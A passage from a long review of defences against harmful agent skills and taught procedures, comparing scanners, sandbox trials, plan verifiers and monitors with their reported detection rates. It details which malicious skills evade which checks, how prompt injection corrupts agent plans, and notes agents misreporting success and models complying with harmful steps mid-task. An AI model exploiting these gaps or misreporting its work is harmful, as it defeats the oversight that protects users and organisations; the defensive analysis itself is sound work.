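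The paper's abstract reports a 71.8 per cent increase for this mechanism, which is a relative rise from 15.7 to 27.0 per cent, or 11.3 percentage points. But the related description didn't come from another skill, so more than half of the total rise occurred without any combination of skills. On 52 of the cases, Xie and colleagues also tried an advisory skill that reported only plain findings. The models then approved 18.4 per cent of the requests, compared with 14.6 per cent with unrelated material and 35.1 per cent with the related description alone. Text that made the request seem expected or already half approved raised approvals, whereas adding a skill did little by itself.

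### A count of possibilities and a test of outcomes

SkillReact and SCR-Bench measure different parts of the risk. Wang and colleagues estimate how many paths a real registry contains, but not the formula's a or q. Xie and colleagues measure how often harm follows in scenarios built around a path, so a is probably much higher there than in everyday use. Multiplying 4 per cent by 33.6 per cent would give a meaningless number, because the scenarios don't come from the registry's risky pairs.

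SkillReact gives better evidence on whether checking skills one at a time misses risky combinations, and even its lower estimate suggests that such checks miss thousands of pairs in one registry. SCR-Bench is more informative about what agents do with such pairs, which depends mainly on the model. It will probably remain influential after its figures are out of date, since Gandhi and colleagues describe it as the only public benchmark with labelled cases of several skills working together, and they used it to test their own scanner.

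The share of random pairs that are risky hardly matters to a malicious instructor, because he needs only one pair that works and he can choose it. He can also raise a, because a procedure tells the agent which skills to use and in what order. In most of these experiments, the attacker had to hope that the agent would take the path, or lure it there with text planted in an email or a web page. None of the experiments tested a procedure that an instructor had taught the agent.

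## What can be checked when a procedure is taught?

A platform, a colleague or a future user can inspect a taught procedure before anyone runs it, when it can't yet do damage. They can make five kinds of checks.

| Check | What it examines | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern scan | Code and prose, compared with fixed rules | The purpose of an ordinary-looking step |
| Review by a language model | The files, or selected parts of them | Facts outside the files, such as who ought to receive a document |
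| Trial run in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) | What an agent does with test data | Anything the test doesn't trigger |
| Human review | The draft, or the files and recent changes | Whatever the reviewer doesn't read or understand |
| Check of the installed set | The abilities of the new skill and of those already installed | Whether any data will move between them |

None of the five can judge a step whose safety depends on a file or recipient that the user supplies later.

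### Pattern scans

In *SkillsMetric*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) built a five-stage pattern scanner and measured which attacks it misses. The first stage counts dangerous keywords and commands, and the second looks for blocks of text whose statistics suggest encoded content. The third traces whether a script takes data from a sensitive source, transforms it and passes it to something that sends it out. The fourth looks for unusual combinations of software libraries, and the fifth compares the skill's stated purpose with what its code does. The scanner combines the results in a weighted sum to give a score out of 100, and flags any skill that scores 25 or more.

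The third stage carries the most weight, and it already checks steps in combination. Legitimate software commonly reads a password file or sends data, but a complete chain from one to the other is rare. However, the stage traces data only through code. In many skills, the agent itself carries the data from one step to the next by following written instructions, so the stage has no code to trace.

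The researchers tested the scanner on 2,000 harmless skills and 266 malicious ones, most of which they made by inserting an attack into a real skill. The AUC was 0.93, meaning the scanner scored a random malicious skill above a random harmless one 93 per cent of the time. At the chosen threshold, it caught 62 per cent of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged about 5 per cent of the harmless ones.

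The scanner's detection rate varied widely between the 16 types of attack. It caught 93 per cent of the skills that stole data but only 42 per cent of those that manipulated the agent through prose, and none of the 11 that destroyed files. With so few samples, the true detection rate for file destruction could be as high as 28 per cent, but there is a convincing explanation for why the scanner missed these skills. They use the same commands as legitimate clean-up scripts, and telling them apart requires knowing what is in the folder and why someone wants it deleted. The same difficulty arises with any harmful procedure made of ordinary steps. The test set included only three "split module" attacks, apparently the type closest to compositional harm, and the scanner caught one.

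Chen, Ji and colleagues also scanned the SKILL.md files of 138,133 real skills and flagged 1.75 per cent. The highest scores went mostly to legitimate security tools. If about 0.16 per cent of real skills are malicious, as Liu and colleagues found, and the scanner catches 62 per cent of them, only about one flag in 18 would be correct. A platform could therefore use such a scanner to choose which skills to review, but not which to block.

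### Review by a language model

A language model can assess what a step is for. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines this ability with fixed rules. The system first lists every sensitive operation in a skill, such as reading a file, running a command or sending data. It then draws a graph linking each operation to the files, addresses and values involved, which can show whether the file read in one step is the file sent in another. Finally, it uses the rules and a model to assess the graph. The paper's example is a skill whose harm is spread across its instructions, a settings file and a script, and is not explicit in any of them.

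MalSkills caught 92 of 100 malicious skills from reported incidents and wrongly flagged 5 of 100 popular harmless ones. The best of five rival scanners, made by Cisco, caught 96 per cent of the malicious skills it gave a clear verdict on, but wrongly flagged 23 per cent of the harmless ones. The model's judgement of the graph accounts for most of the difference. When the researchers removed it and left only the rules, false alarms rose from 5 to 49. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in place of GPT-5.3-Codex, MalSkills caught 70 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 14 harmless ones.

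Of these scanners, MalSkills comes closest to checking the whole procedure, because it analyzes how operations connect. But it starts from a list of sensitive operations, and most of the harmful skills it missed did their harm through advice and documentation instead. An instruction to pay an invoice or change an approver might not be on the list.

The researchers then scanned 150,108 skills from seven registries. MalSkills flagged 620, and reviewers confirmed 400 as malicious. Of these, 262 came from three registries whose own security checks had missed them. At the benchmark's false-positive rate of 5 per cent, the scan would have produced about 7,500 false alarms, but it produced only 220. Popular skills may do more that looks risky than the average skill does. If the benchmark's harmless skills were so unlike those in the registries, its malicious skills may have been too, and the recall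 of 92 per cent may not hold in the registries.

A cheaper detector, published in June 2026, has a model read only part of each skill. Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, start from the idea that an inserted instruction can work only if the agent's model attends to it. "Attention" here is a measurable quantity, the weight that a model gives to each piece of text when it processes the rest. The detector, Locate-and-Judge, works in four steps:

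1. It splits the skill into spans, such as paragraphs, list items and blocks of code.
2. A very small model reads the whole skill, and the detector ranks the spans by the attention they receive.
3. A larger model judges each of the top five spans separately, with a little surrounding text.
4. The detector flags the skill if the highest of the five scores passes a threshold.

In the laboratory test, the detector caught 11 of 21 malicious skills (52 per cent) without any false alarms. The larger model caught 10 when it judged every span. Ranking by attention kept the malicious span in the top five in 86 per cent of cases, no better than counting suspicious keywords, but it did better than keyword counting when ten spans were kept.

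Scanning 134,934 real skills cost about $34. Two reviewers examined 359 flagged skills and confirmed 131 as malicious. The reported precision of 83 per cent leaves out 121 skills on which the reviewers disagreed and 80 tools made for security testing. Of all 359 skills reviewed, 36 per cent were confirmed as malicious.

Locate-and-Judge found 109 of those 131 skills. Only a comparison method, in which the same model read each skill in full, found the other 22, and it found 81 in total. The difference was largest for the 82 skills that posed as something useful, of which Locate-and-Judge found 68 and the full reading found 37. Etteib and colleagues suggest that pages of innocent documentation distract a model that reads everything.

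That result supports reading in pieces, but only for skills in which some piece is bad. The detector uses the highest of five span scores, so if every span is acceptable, it would miss, almost by design, a harm that arises only from their combination. A full reading at least shows the model all the steps together. It would have cost about $76 for the whole collection, so a marketplace could easily afford both kinds of reading.

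### Trial runs

A trial run shows what an agent does with a skill, which the skill's text may not reveal. Liu and colleagues used trial runs in their pipeline for finding malicious skills. Wang, Wang and colleagues later tested that pipeline, the only rival method in their comparison that used trial runs, and it caught 9 of the 100 malicious skills. They attributed much of this poor result to the rules that decide which skills reach the pipeline's later stages.

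A malicious skill can also pass a test because the agent running it is cautious, and the next user's agent may be less so. Chen, Ji and colleagues ran malicious skills in a sandbox that held fake credentials with a unique marker, and recorded whether the marker leaked. It leaked in 1 of 150 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and in 12 of 236 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every one of those skills was malicious, yet a test that watched only for leaked credentials would have passed at least 94 per cent of them. The agents' caution may not explain all of these passes, because some of the skills had other aims and the sandbox's limits on network access may have stopped others.

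The agents' written output was more informative than the leaks. Claude's output mentioned a danger in 69 per cent of runs on attacks that used code, and the pattern scanner flagged 68 per cent of the same kinds of attack. The two tended to catch different attacks, with Claude doing much better on programs in unreadable binary form (84 per cent against 42) and the scanner doing better on content hidden inside other data (93 per cent against 56). The measure for Claude is loose, since a word such as "warning" or "credential" was enough to count, but the difference in what they caught is a reason to use both methods together.

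### Checking a new skill against the installed ones

None of the scanners above considers what else the user has installed. The check that Wang and colleagues propose for SkillReact does. Let U be the pooled capabilities of the skills already installed and Cap(s) those of the new skill s. A forbidden combination f raises an alarm when

f ⊆ U ∪ Cap(s), but f ⊄ U.

In words, the new skill completes a combination that the installed skills did not already contain. For the file reader and the network sender, U = {r} and Cap(s) = {n}, so adding the sender completes {r, n}. The checker blocks the installation if the combination is critical and otherwise gives a warning. A second mode lists the pairs responsible, with the text or code that led to each capability label. On the full collection of 1,520 skills, both modes took under a millisecond per installation.

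The second half of the condition prevents repeated warnings, but it also means that each forbidden combination can trigger only one warning as the collection grows. Suppose a user's first skill is an ordinary expense tool that reads files and sends them. The combination for data theft is then already in U, and no later skill will trigger a warning for it. More than half of the skills in the registry matched some forbidden combination by themselves, so many users would quickly lose warnings this way. The check becomes less useful the more an agent can already do.

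The two modes also differ when three skills each supply one part of a combination. The first mode detects the combination because it pools everything, but the second lists only pairs, so the user would get an alarm with no explanation.

Wang and colleagues say the check is complete only for their ten combinations, and only if the capability labels are correct. Most of the flags in SkillReact's audit were wrong, so users would probably learn to click through the warnings.

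### What Anthropic's customers get

Anthropic's products combine several of these checks, but some don't apply to recorded procedures. An employee who records her expense routine can read the proposed skill before she saves it. However, Anthropic offers recording on its Pro, Max and Team plans but not on Enterprise plans, which are the only ones with automatic scanning. According to Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*, scanning also doesn't cover skills people create with Claude, which rely on Claude's built-in safeguards. The main automatic protection for a recorded skill is therefore the judgement of the model that writes it. Scanning would presumably apply if someone later uploaded a copy to an Enterprise organisation.

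For skills that come from elsewhere, Claude reviews the contents whenever somebody uploads or edits one, usually within two minutes. There are three possible results:

- **Pass:** the skill installs normally.
- **Warn:** Claude couldn't fully verify the skill, and the user must acknowledge a caution before using it.
- **Fail:** the scan found malicious content, and the skill stays blocked unless someone with the right permission allows that version.

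Anthropic turned scanning on by default for Enterprise organisations that hadn't chosen a setting before 2 October 2026. The scanning doesn't cover skills that were already there, or organisations with certain privacy and encryption arrangements. Anthropic cautions that a pass means only that the scan found no sign of a skill built to misuse its access, and it hasn't published detection or false-alarm rates. The security company Trail of Bits tested other providers' scanners in June 2026 and reports in *The sorry state of skill distribution* that it got harmful skills past several that were in use.

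People can also review skills before a whole organisation gets them. According to Anthropic's *Provision and manage skills for your organization*, an owner can require approval for every skill an employee wants to publish to the shared library. The reviewer sees who submitted the skill, every file, the scan result, up to three possible duplicates and, for an update, what has changed. Each approval covers one fixed version, which colleagues keep using until someone approves the next. This fixes a weakness in the general skill format, where one approval can carry over to text nobody has reviewed.

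Many skills never reach such a reviewer. Publishing normally defaults to "open", which requires no approval, on Team plans and in Enterprise organisations that have scanning turned on and haven't chosen a setting. Owners' submissions also skip review. Employees can share a skill directly with colleagues without approval, and if the author changes it, recipients get the new version automatically the next time they use it. A shared skill stays off until the recipient enables it, and Anthropic's *Use skills in Claude* advises recipients to read the files first, even when the skill comes from a colleague, but this advice covers later versions less well than the first.

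The reviewer's screen doesn't appear to show the original recording or the other skills recipients have installed. A careful reviewer may still be the best defence against a dishonest employee, because she has information that a scanner lacks, such as which supplier the company pays and who is supposed to see client documents. Nobody seems to have measured how often such reviewers catch a harmful skill.

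### Admitting only procedures that have worked

Zep AI sells memory systems for agents. In *Learning by Doing*, published in November 2026, the company says its service writes skills from records of agents' runs and requires evidence that a procedure worked before making the skill available.

When an agent finishes a task, it first reports the outcome. Zep stores this report separately from any verification, because an agent may claim success after a failure. Only a registered tool, an authorised person or an outside system such as a test suite can provide strong verification, and only strongly verified successes can support a new skill. Zep confirms who submitted a result, but acknowledges that this doesn't prove the result is true.

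One model, the Reflector, proposes a skill and cites the recorded events behind each claim. Ordinary code confirms that the cited events exist. A second model, the Curator, decides whether they support the claim. A failed run can be cited to show what might go wrong, but not to support a step. Scanners look for private data and for instructions that came from a tool's output, since an attacker might have planted them there.

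Before a skill goes live, Zep checks its evidence, the conditions under which it applies, any conflict with existing skills and any tests the customer requires. By default, it then admits the skill automatically. Customers can require human approval for all skills or for those that use particular tools, and a program can't give that approval on a person's behalf. Zep keeps every version, and restoring an old one creates a new version. If someone deletes a run, every skill that cites it becomes unavailable at once. This is an advantage over memory systems in which a harmful instruction survives the deletion of its source.

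These controls address false claims of success and planted instructions, but they do much less about a harmful procedure that works. If a run included a harmful step, the record contains that step, so the citation is accurate and the Curator can correctly call the claim supported, even though none of this shows that the step should be repeated.

Later success makes matters worse, because Zep ranks skills in search partly by the weight

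w = (k × n/(n + 1) + s) / (k + t),

where n is the number of separate successful attempts behind the skill, t the number of later uses with a strongly verified outcome, s the number of those that succeeded, and k a constant that sets how much the original evidence counts. Taking k as 10 for illustration, a skill based on one attempt starts at 0.5. After 20 successful uses it reaches 25/30, or 0.83. A procedure that files every expense report correctly and leaks something each time would rise in exactly the same way.

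Zep lists unsafe procedures as a threat. It addresses this threat by not running skills itself and by letting customers require human approval for sensitive tools. The paper's evaluation measures how much the skills help agents complete tasks, and none of its six research questions concerns an attack.

### Which check would catch a procedure that works and does harm?

Suppose an instructor teaches an agent to file expense reports, and the procedure also sends a copy of the client's documents to someone who shouldn't have them. The report still arrives, the manager approves it, and the employee gets her money.

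A pattern scan would find files being read and sent, which the procedure is meant to do. Locate-and-Judge would probably evaluate the extra message by itself, and sending somebody a copy is normal office work. SkillReact's check would give the same result with or without the extra recipient. Zep's verifier would correctly report success on the task it checked.

A model that read the whole skill would have a better chance, since it could detect that filing the report doesn't require the second message. MalSkills could also establish that the procedure sent the client's documents. Neither could determine from the files whether the recipient was an auditor or a competitor. In a trial run, the extra message would appear in the log, but someone would have to recognise that the address was wrong. A reviewer from the same company might recognise this immediately if the address was in the skill.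 If the instruction was only to copy "the usual contact", she couldn't check the address until the agent ran the skill.

Zep lets customers set their own tests, which could also catch this procedure, but only if a test checked both that the report arrived and that nothing else left the company. Most tests of success check only the intended result, because there are too many possible side effects to test for them all. A company could still write tests for the few it fears most, such as payments to new accounts or messages to outsiders.

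### Asking for the goal and refusing the lesson

Checking steps against a purpose requires a statement of that purpose. OpenAI advises users to tell Codex their goal before they start recording. This is meant to produce better skills, but a reviewer could also use the stated goal to check whether it requires each step. Mininger and Laird's robot tried to connect each step to the goal. A safety check could do the same, then ask a person about any step it couldn't connect. No one appears to have tested this on skills.

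An honest instructor would lose little by answering, and a careless one might notice a step that doesn't belong. A malicious instructor can lie, or choose a goal broad enough to cover everything, such as filing the report "and keeping the relevant people informed". Even when nobody lies, the check may be difficult in practice. In SkillsMetric, the stage that compares a skill's description with its behaviour has the smallest weight of the five, because honest authors describe their skills inconsistently.

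The agent could also refuse to learn. Roboticists have worked on refusal for longer than anyone has studied skills. *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) presented an early mechanism that let a robot reject an instruction and explain why, and demonstrated it in a simple exchange with a person. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) argued that robots that understand language must be able to reject commands that violate norms and could hurt people, and that the wording of a refusal matters as well as the decision.

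To refuse an order, a robot needs a standard that doesn't depend on the person giving it. The system in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (2018) checks a database of permissions before acting. Its entries take forms such as allow(Φ, O) and forbid(Φ, O), where Φ is an action and O an object. The system also learns general rules from these entries, but the entries come from a human instructor. Unless another person had authority over the permissions, someone who wanted the robot to take a colleague's property could first teach it that doing so was allowed.

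Scheutz, in *Ethical Aspects and Challenges for Interactive Task Learning*, notes that teaching by conversation lets an instructor explain the norms around a task as well as the steps. A robot might never infer those norms by watching. An instruction to build a fence, for example, doesn't normally mention that the wood mustn't come from the neighbour's fence. But this makes the instructor responsible for the robot's ethics, and Scheutz asks what happens if the instructor has a malicious agenda, and who should be allowed to teach a robot. He found no good answers and concluded that robots need built-in safeguards against unethical behaviour. A company can at least separate teaching procedures from setting rules, so that the employee who teaches an expense procedure can't also change the rule about who may receive client documents.

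Modern language models learn many norms in training, so they depend less on the instructor than these robots did. But they apply those norms less reliably in the middle of a task than when asked about an instruction beforehand. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) gave a model control of a robot arm and told it to move harmful objects to places where, as is common knowledge, they could hurt a child or a pet. The model tended to carry out such instructions when it was already working through the task, but declined them when the researchers first asked about the instruction as a separate question.

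The experiment had only 15 robot trials, and the harm was plain from a single instruction, so it doesn't show that a model would recognise a harmful combination of steps. It does suggest an inexpensive precaution. Before saving a procedure, the platform could ask a model in a separate session, where it has no task to finish, whether anyone should carry out the procedure.

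## What can be checked in a plan before it runs?

When an employee asks the agent to run a procedure, she names the trip, and the agent can see what else she has installed. This provides some of the facts that a reviewer lacks when the procedure is taught. If the agent then writes out its full plan before acting, a plan-level check can cover the whole sequence with some of the real values filled in.

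### Writing the plan first

Many agents never write such a plan, because they choose one action at a time, a design called ReAct (short for "reason and act"). *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes an alternative called plan-then-execute. One model, the planner, turns the request into a full list of steps, and an executor, which can be a cheaper model or an ordinary program, carries them out. A verifier may read the plan before the executor starts. It can be a person, another model or a program that applies fixed rules. Del Rosario and colleagues advise giving an automated verifier a different prompt or model from the planner's, to make it less likely to repeat the planner's mistakes.

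The main security benefit of finishing the plan before the agent reads any outside material is protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document. A hidden instruction can't add a step to the finished plan, but it can still corrupt the data that one step passes to the next. For example, an agent that planned to summarise a report from a website and email it to the chief executive would follow its plan and send her whatever the attacker had put in the report.

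The planner has to read a skill to learn its steps, so if the skill is malicious, the harmful step is in the plan from the start. Planning first doesn't remove that step, but it lets a verifier read the whole plan before it runs. How much this helps depends on what the verifier compares the plan with.

### A rule about what may follow what

Suppose a company has a rule that an agent may send nothing outside after it has read a confidential file. Before a program can apply this rule to a plan, someone has to write it in a formal language. Temporal logic suits rules about order because it adds ideas such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. In a version called computation tree logic, the rule is

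AG (read → AG ¬send).

The symbols have these meanings:

- "read" is true at a step that opens a confidential file, and "send" is true at a step that sends something outside the company.
- ¬ means "not", and → means "if the left side is true, so is the right".
- G, for "globally", means at this step and at every later one.
- A, for "all", means on every path, whichever branches the plan takes.

In words, whenever the agent opens a confidential file, it must send nothing outside from then on, whatever path it follows. Here is a four-step plan that an agent might write from a harmful expense skill:

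| Step | Action | read | send |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the client's contract to find the project code | true | false |
| 2 | Fill in the expense form | false | false |
| 3 | Submit the form to the company's own finance system | false | false |
| 4 | Email a copy of the contract to an outside address | false | true |

The company allows each of these actions because its agents open contracts and email outsiders every day. To apply the rule, a checker looks for steps where "read" is true and finds step 1. The part after the arrow then requires "send" to be false at steps 1 through 4. Because "send" is true at step 4, the checker rejects the plan before the agent opens anything.

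Suppose step 4 is instead an email asking the hotel for a missing receipt. The email contains nothing from the contract, but the columns of true and false values are unchanged, so the checker also rejects this harmless plan.

In 2000, Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* drew almost the same rule as a machine with two states. The program may send messages in the first state, but reading any file moves the machine permanently into the second, where the program may not send. Schneider also explained why such rules block too much. As McLean had shown, whether one run leaked information depends partly on what the program would have done in other runs, which a monitor watching a single run can't observe. The monitor can only enforce a stricter rule, which prevents the leak but also blocks some harmless behaviour. A checker that reads the plan has more information, because it can examine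 every path through the plan. Schneider left open how much this helps.

One improvement is to track the data instead of the order of the steps, and forbid any outside message that contains something derived from a confidential file. This rule would allow the email to the hotel and block the copied contract. But it would also stop an employee from sending a contract to the client who signed it. The rule is hard to apply when a language model that has read the contract writes the email, because the model may repeat part of the contract without leaving a record.

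### How many rules can a checker settle in advance?

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks plans against rules of this kind, and the rule above follows one of its ten templates. The planner writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. CaMeLoT turns the program into a map of its steps and branches, and labels each step with the tool it calls and the sources of the tool's inputs. A model checker then searches every path through the map for violations of the rules. If it finds one, it returns the path where it occurs, and the planner tries to repair the plan.

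The rules can also require something to happen. With F, for "eventually", a company could write AG (pay → AF log) to require a log entry after every payment. A monitor can't enforce this by blocking one bad action, because the entry might still come until the run ends. A plan checker can detect in advance that a path has a payment with no later log entry.

CaMeLoT extends CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that tracks where values come from and applies its policies while the plan runs. Nikolaou and colleagues translated CaMeL's policies for a standard set of agent tasks and could check 22 of the 28 before the run. The other six depend on facts that the plan doesn't contain, such as who can currently read a shared file.

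When CaMeLoT can't determine whether a value is trustworthy, it treats the value as untrusted. This is safe, but it can block harmless tasks. In a test on 97 tasks with no attacks, CaMeLoT blocked at least 17, although the researchers had switched off nearly all plan repair, which might have allowed some of them to run. CaMeL blocked the same 17 during the run, so the blocking probably has more to do with strict policies than with when the check happens.

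### Proving a plan against written rules

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, November 2026) reports the fullest test of plan checking so far. Its system tries to prove that a plan obeys a company's rules, then enforces the same rules while the agent works.

The preparation happens once for each kind of work. A language model reads the company's policy and the descriptions of its tools and drafts formal rules, which people correct and complete. In one example, an airline requires its agent to confirm that a customer hasn't already flown any part of a booking before cancelling it. The rule is

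∀c: Cancel. ∃c′: No-Flown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.id = c.id ∧ c′.result = true.

Every call that cancels a booking must come after a call that checked the same booking and found that the customer had flown none of it.

When a request arrives, the planner writes a plan with branches. Each point in the plan is a state, and each move to another state may call a tool. A move can also have a condition, called a guard, such as "the customer booked within the last 24 hours". One faulty plan in the paper never checks whether the customer has already taken any of the flights. It looks up the booking, works out its age, cancels it if it is less than a day old and otherwise declines the request.

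Soteria translates the plan and the rules into the language of Dafny, a tool for proving facts about programs. The translation keeps a log of the relevant calls along each path. On the path that ends in a cancellation, the log contains a cancellation but no flight check, so the required c′ doesn't exist and the proof fails. Soteria then sends the failed rule to the planner and requests a new plan, up to eight times in the main experiments. Dafny also checks that each call meets the tool's own requirements and that the agent can't get stuck halfway. If no plan passes every check, Soteria uses the best one it has and gives the agent a warning that lists the rules it couldn't prove.

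The proof can be completed without knowing whether the customer has flown, as long as the plan includes a step to check this and makes cancelling depend on the answer. A company could treat recipients the same way, by requiring the agent to look up every outside address in a list of approved contacts before sending anything to it. A taught procedure that copied documents to "the usual contact" would then fail the proof unless it included the lookup. If it did, an unapproved address would fail the lookup during the run. This is a promising way to handle values that are unknown before the run, though nobody appears to have tried it on taught procedures, and somebody would have to keep the list up to date.

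The language model that carries out the plan may depart from it, so a monitor checks each proposed tool call during the run. It blocks any call that would break a rule, given everything the agent has done so far. The agent can then look in the plan for another way to proceed.

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 in airline customer service, 114 in retail customer service and 43 involving files, documents and terminals. With four different models, Soteria never broke any of the 98 rules. No rival system avoided violations in more than 93 per cent of tasks. Soteria also completed more tasks within the rules than its rivals. With Claude Opus 4.6, it succeeded on 88.0 per cent of airline tasks, compared with 56.0 per cent for the best alternative, and on 90.4 per cent of retail tasks, compared with 46.5 per cent.

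The perfect record is less impressive than it sounds, because the monitor blocks violations of the same rules the researchers used to score the results. The improvement in completed tasks is more informative, but it may depend on how much effort goes into planning. When He and colleagues ran the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini and allowed only three attempts at repair, Soteria averaged 50.8 per cent and the best rival 48.0 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. On the file and document tasks, Opus 4.6 completed 30.2 per cent with no safeguards and 18.6 per cent with Soteria, but only 11.6 per cent of the unguarded attempts succeeded without breaking the rules.

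In a further experiment on the airline tasks, He and colleagues added one part of the system at a time, which shows how much the proof contributes by itself. The table gives the number of rule violations at each step.

| System | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 29 | 25 |
| Plan without proof | 13 | 27 |
| Plan with proof | 10 | 24 |
| Plan with proof and reusable sub-plans | 12 | 22 |
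| Full system, with monitor | 0 | 0 |

Proof-checking the plan removed only three violations for each model, and the monitor removed the rest. At least for GPT-5.4-mini, most of the violations left after the proof probably happened because the agent didn't follow a good plan, not because the plan was bad. When it had reusable sub-plans that Soteria had already verified, 65 of its 68 planning attempts ended in a plan that passed the proof. Soteria also has a strict mode that permits only the actions in the plan, but the main results don't use it.

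None of these tests included a malicious instructor, but the method has an important advantage against one because the rules come from the company. The proof works the same way whether an honest planner or a dishonest colleague chose the plan's steps.

### Comparing actions with the request alone

*PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, April 2026) uses the user's request as the standard for checking the agent's actions, so no one has to write rules. A separate planner receives only the request and descriptions of the available tools, and produces a reference set of the actions needed to fulfil the request. The planner doesn't receive the emails, web pages or documents that the agent reads, so instructions hidden in them can't influence it.

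PlanGuard then compares each action that the agent proposes with the reference set:

- If the tool and its inputs match an action in the set exactly, the action goes ahead.
- If the set doesn't contain the tool at all, PlanGuard blocks the action.
- If the set contains the tool but with different inputs, a language model decides whether the difference is harmless, such as "lastweek" for "last_week", or a departure from what the user wanted.

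Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 cases of prompt injection. They used DeepSeek-V3.2 for both the agent and PlanGuard, and told the agent to obey any command it found in a tool's results, so that the agent's own resistance to attacks wouldn't mask PlanGuard's effect. PlanGuard reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 72.8 per cent to zero, and wrongly blocked 1.49 per cent of harmless actions. Without the language model that judges differing inputs, it still stopped every attack but wrongly blocked 27 per cent of harmless actions in one half of the benchmark and 38 per cent in the other.

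The design nearly guarantees the zero, as Gong and Deng acknowledge. The benchmark has 17 tools for the users' tasks and 62 for the attacks, so an injected instruction typically calls for a tool that the request never needed. The result is therefore weak evidence about attacks that use the right tool with the wrong inputs, such as an expense procedure that emails the wrong person. Gong and Deng also concede that if a user asks the agent to pay the bill in an email, the isolated planner can confirm that she wants to pay something but can't verify the amount or the payee, because it hasn't seen the email.

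The approach depends on trusting the user's request, which Gong and Deng call "the absolute root of trust". That is reasonable for prompt injection, where the user is honest and a stranger's web page contains instructions to do something else. But when the user runs a taught procedure, the procedure is part of the request. If the isolated planner reads the procedure, it puts the harmful step in the reference set, and PlanGuard approves the step as an exact match.

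The planner could instead read only what the employee typed, such as "file my March expenses". An extra message to a stranger would then stand out, provided that filing expenses didn't also require email. But so would many legitimate steps, because only the skill specifies which portal to use and whom to copy. The false-alarm rate of 1.49 per cent was measured on tasks without taught procedures, and the rate would probably be much higher here. Even this version protects only an honest user who runs someone else's skill, because an instructor who wants to harm outsiders with his own agent can ask for the harmful step directly.

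CaMeLoT has an optional feature with the same strength and weakness. A model reads the user's request and proposes requirements, including a list of the only side effects the plan may have, such as sending a message. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified exactly the required side effects for 85 of 97 tasks. An error in the other 12 could block something the user wanted or permit something they didn't want.

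### Letting a model judge the plan

A language model can also read the plan and decide whether it looks harmful. *Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with fixed rules on 14 plans for office work in finance, security and personnel. Each plan had three steps that passed ordinary safety filters, but the plan as a whole appeared to break company policy. Eight harmless plans on similar subjects served as a control.

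Fixed rules that trace data through the plan flagged 12 of the 14 suspect plans and none of the harmless ones. A second checker, a model that had to cite the policy clause a plan would break, flagged 10 and also raised no false alarms. A different model, which scored plans against the policy on a five-point scale, flagged all 14, but it also flagged 5 of the 14 versions that the researchers had rewritten to comply with the policy.

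Ahad and colleagues conclude that the data-flow rules and the clause-citing model together detect every confirmed attack. That result is partly circular, because a plan counted as a confirmed attack only if the clause-citing model had flagged it. The tests are also very small, so even with no false alarms among eight harmless plans, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 37 per cent. The plans also don't prove that a check must read the whole plan, since another model found something wrong with a single step in all 14.

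When Ahad and colleagues asked the model that wrote the plans to assess them without further context, it objected to none. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and enforce safe behaviour, also warns that a model that produces an unsafe plan can justify it when criticising its own work.

How a plan is written may matter as much as which judge reads it. In *Factor(U,T)*, a monitor that read only plain-language task instructions did little better than chance at distinguishing malicious instructions from honest ones (AUC 0.52), while a monitor that read the finished code did much better (AUC 0.96). A judge may therefore do better if the planner first turns the prose of a SKILL.md file into specific tool calls and fills in the values it knows.

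### Someone has to write the rules

Soteria and CaMeLoT can both reject a harmful plan without trusting its author, but only if somebody has written a rule against what it does. Writing the rules took He and colleagues a few hours for each of their three sets of tasks, mostly to read the policies and check the model's drafts. That work is easier to justify for a company that runs thousands of similar requests than for a small office where employees teach the agent a new procedure every week and nobody has written down who may receive what.

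Rules can also be wrong. When He and colleagues audited their results, they found mistakes in their rules, corrected some and added others. *NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written policies into checks on tool calls, describes an error similar to the one in the expense case. One clause forbade the agent to forward the contents of an email or file to any address that the account holder hadn't named. The compiler attached the resulting rule to a check on links in the message instead of a check on the recipient. Another rule happened to cover the gap, but reading the written policy alone would not have revealed the error.

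A dishonest employee is also likely to know the company's rules, and can teach a harmful procedure that the rules don't cover. Rules that list the few permitted recipients or payees are safer in this respect than rules that list forbidden ones, because a new recipient or payee is blocked by default. But they also interrupt honest employees more often, for example when a client changes accountants.

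### When the plan keeps changing

These checks work as intended only if the plan is complete and detailed. Del Rosario and colleagues describe a mixed design in which the planner writes broad steps and a ReAct agent works out how to do each one. A verifier might then approve "collect the receipts" before the agent has chosen the twenty tool calls it will make to collect them. OpenAI's Codex has similar freedom to choose how to carry out each step when it runs a recorded skill.

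Soteria also cost more in conversations. In the customer-service tests, it had to write a new plan at every turn because the customer kept supplying new information. An airline task with GPT-5.4-mini cost 12.5 cents, about four times the 3.1 cents it cost with no safeguards. On the file and document tasks, which began with a single request, Soteria was cheaper than the unguarded agent with all four models, partly because the plan prevented wasted steps. When an employee asks for her expenses to be filed and then leaves the agent to work, the task is more like these.

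Long plans may also be hard to check. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that none of the studies it reviewed had used model checking on realistic long tasks, where a plan may contain hundreds of actions. Soteria's plans had a median of eight states in the one experiment that measured their length. Soteria keeps plans short by treating a verified sub-plan as a single step, which should suit office procedures that reuse the same routines.

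For a pure ReAct agent, which has no complete plan to check, the alternative is a monitor that reads its actions as they happen.

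## What can a monitor catch while the procedure runs?

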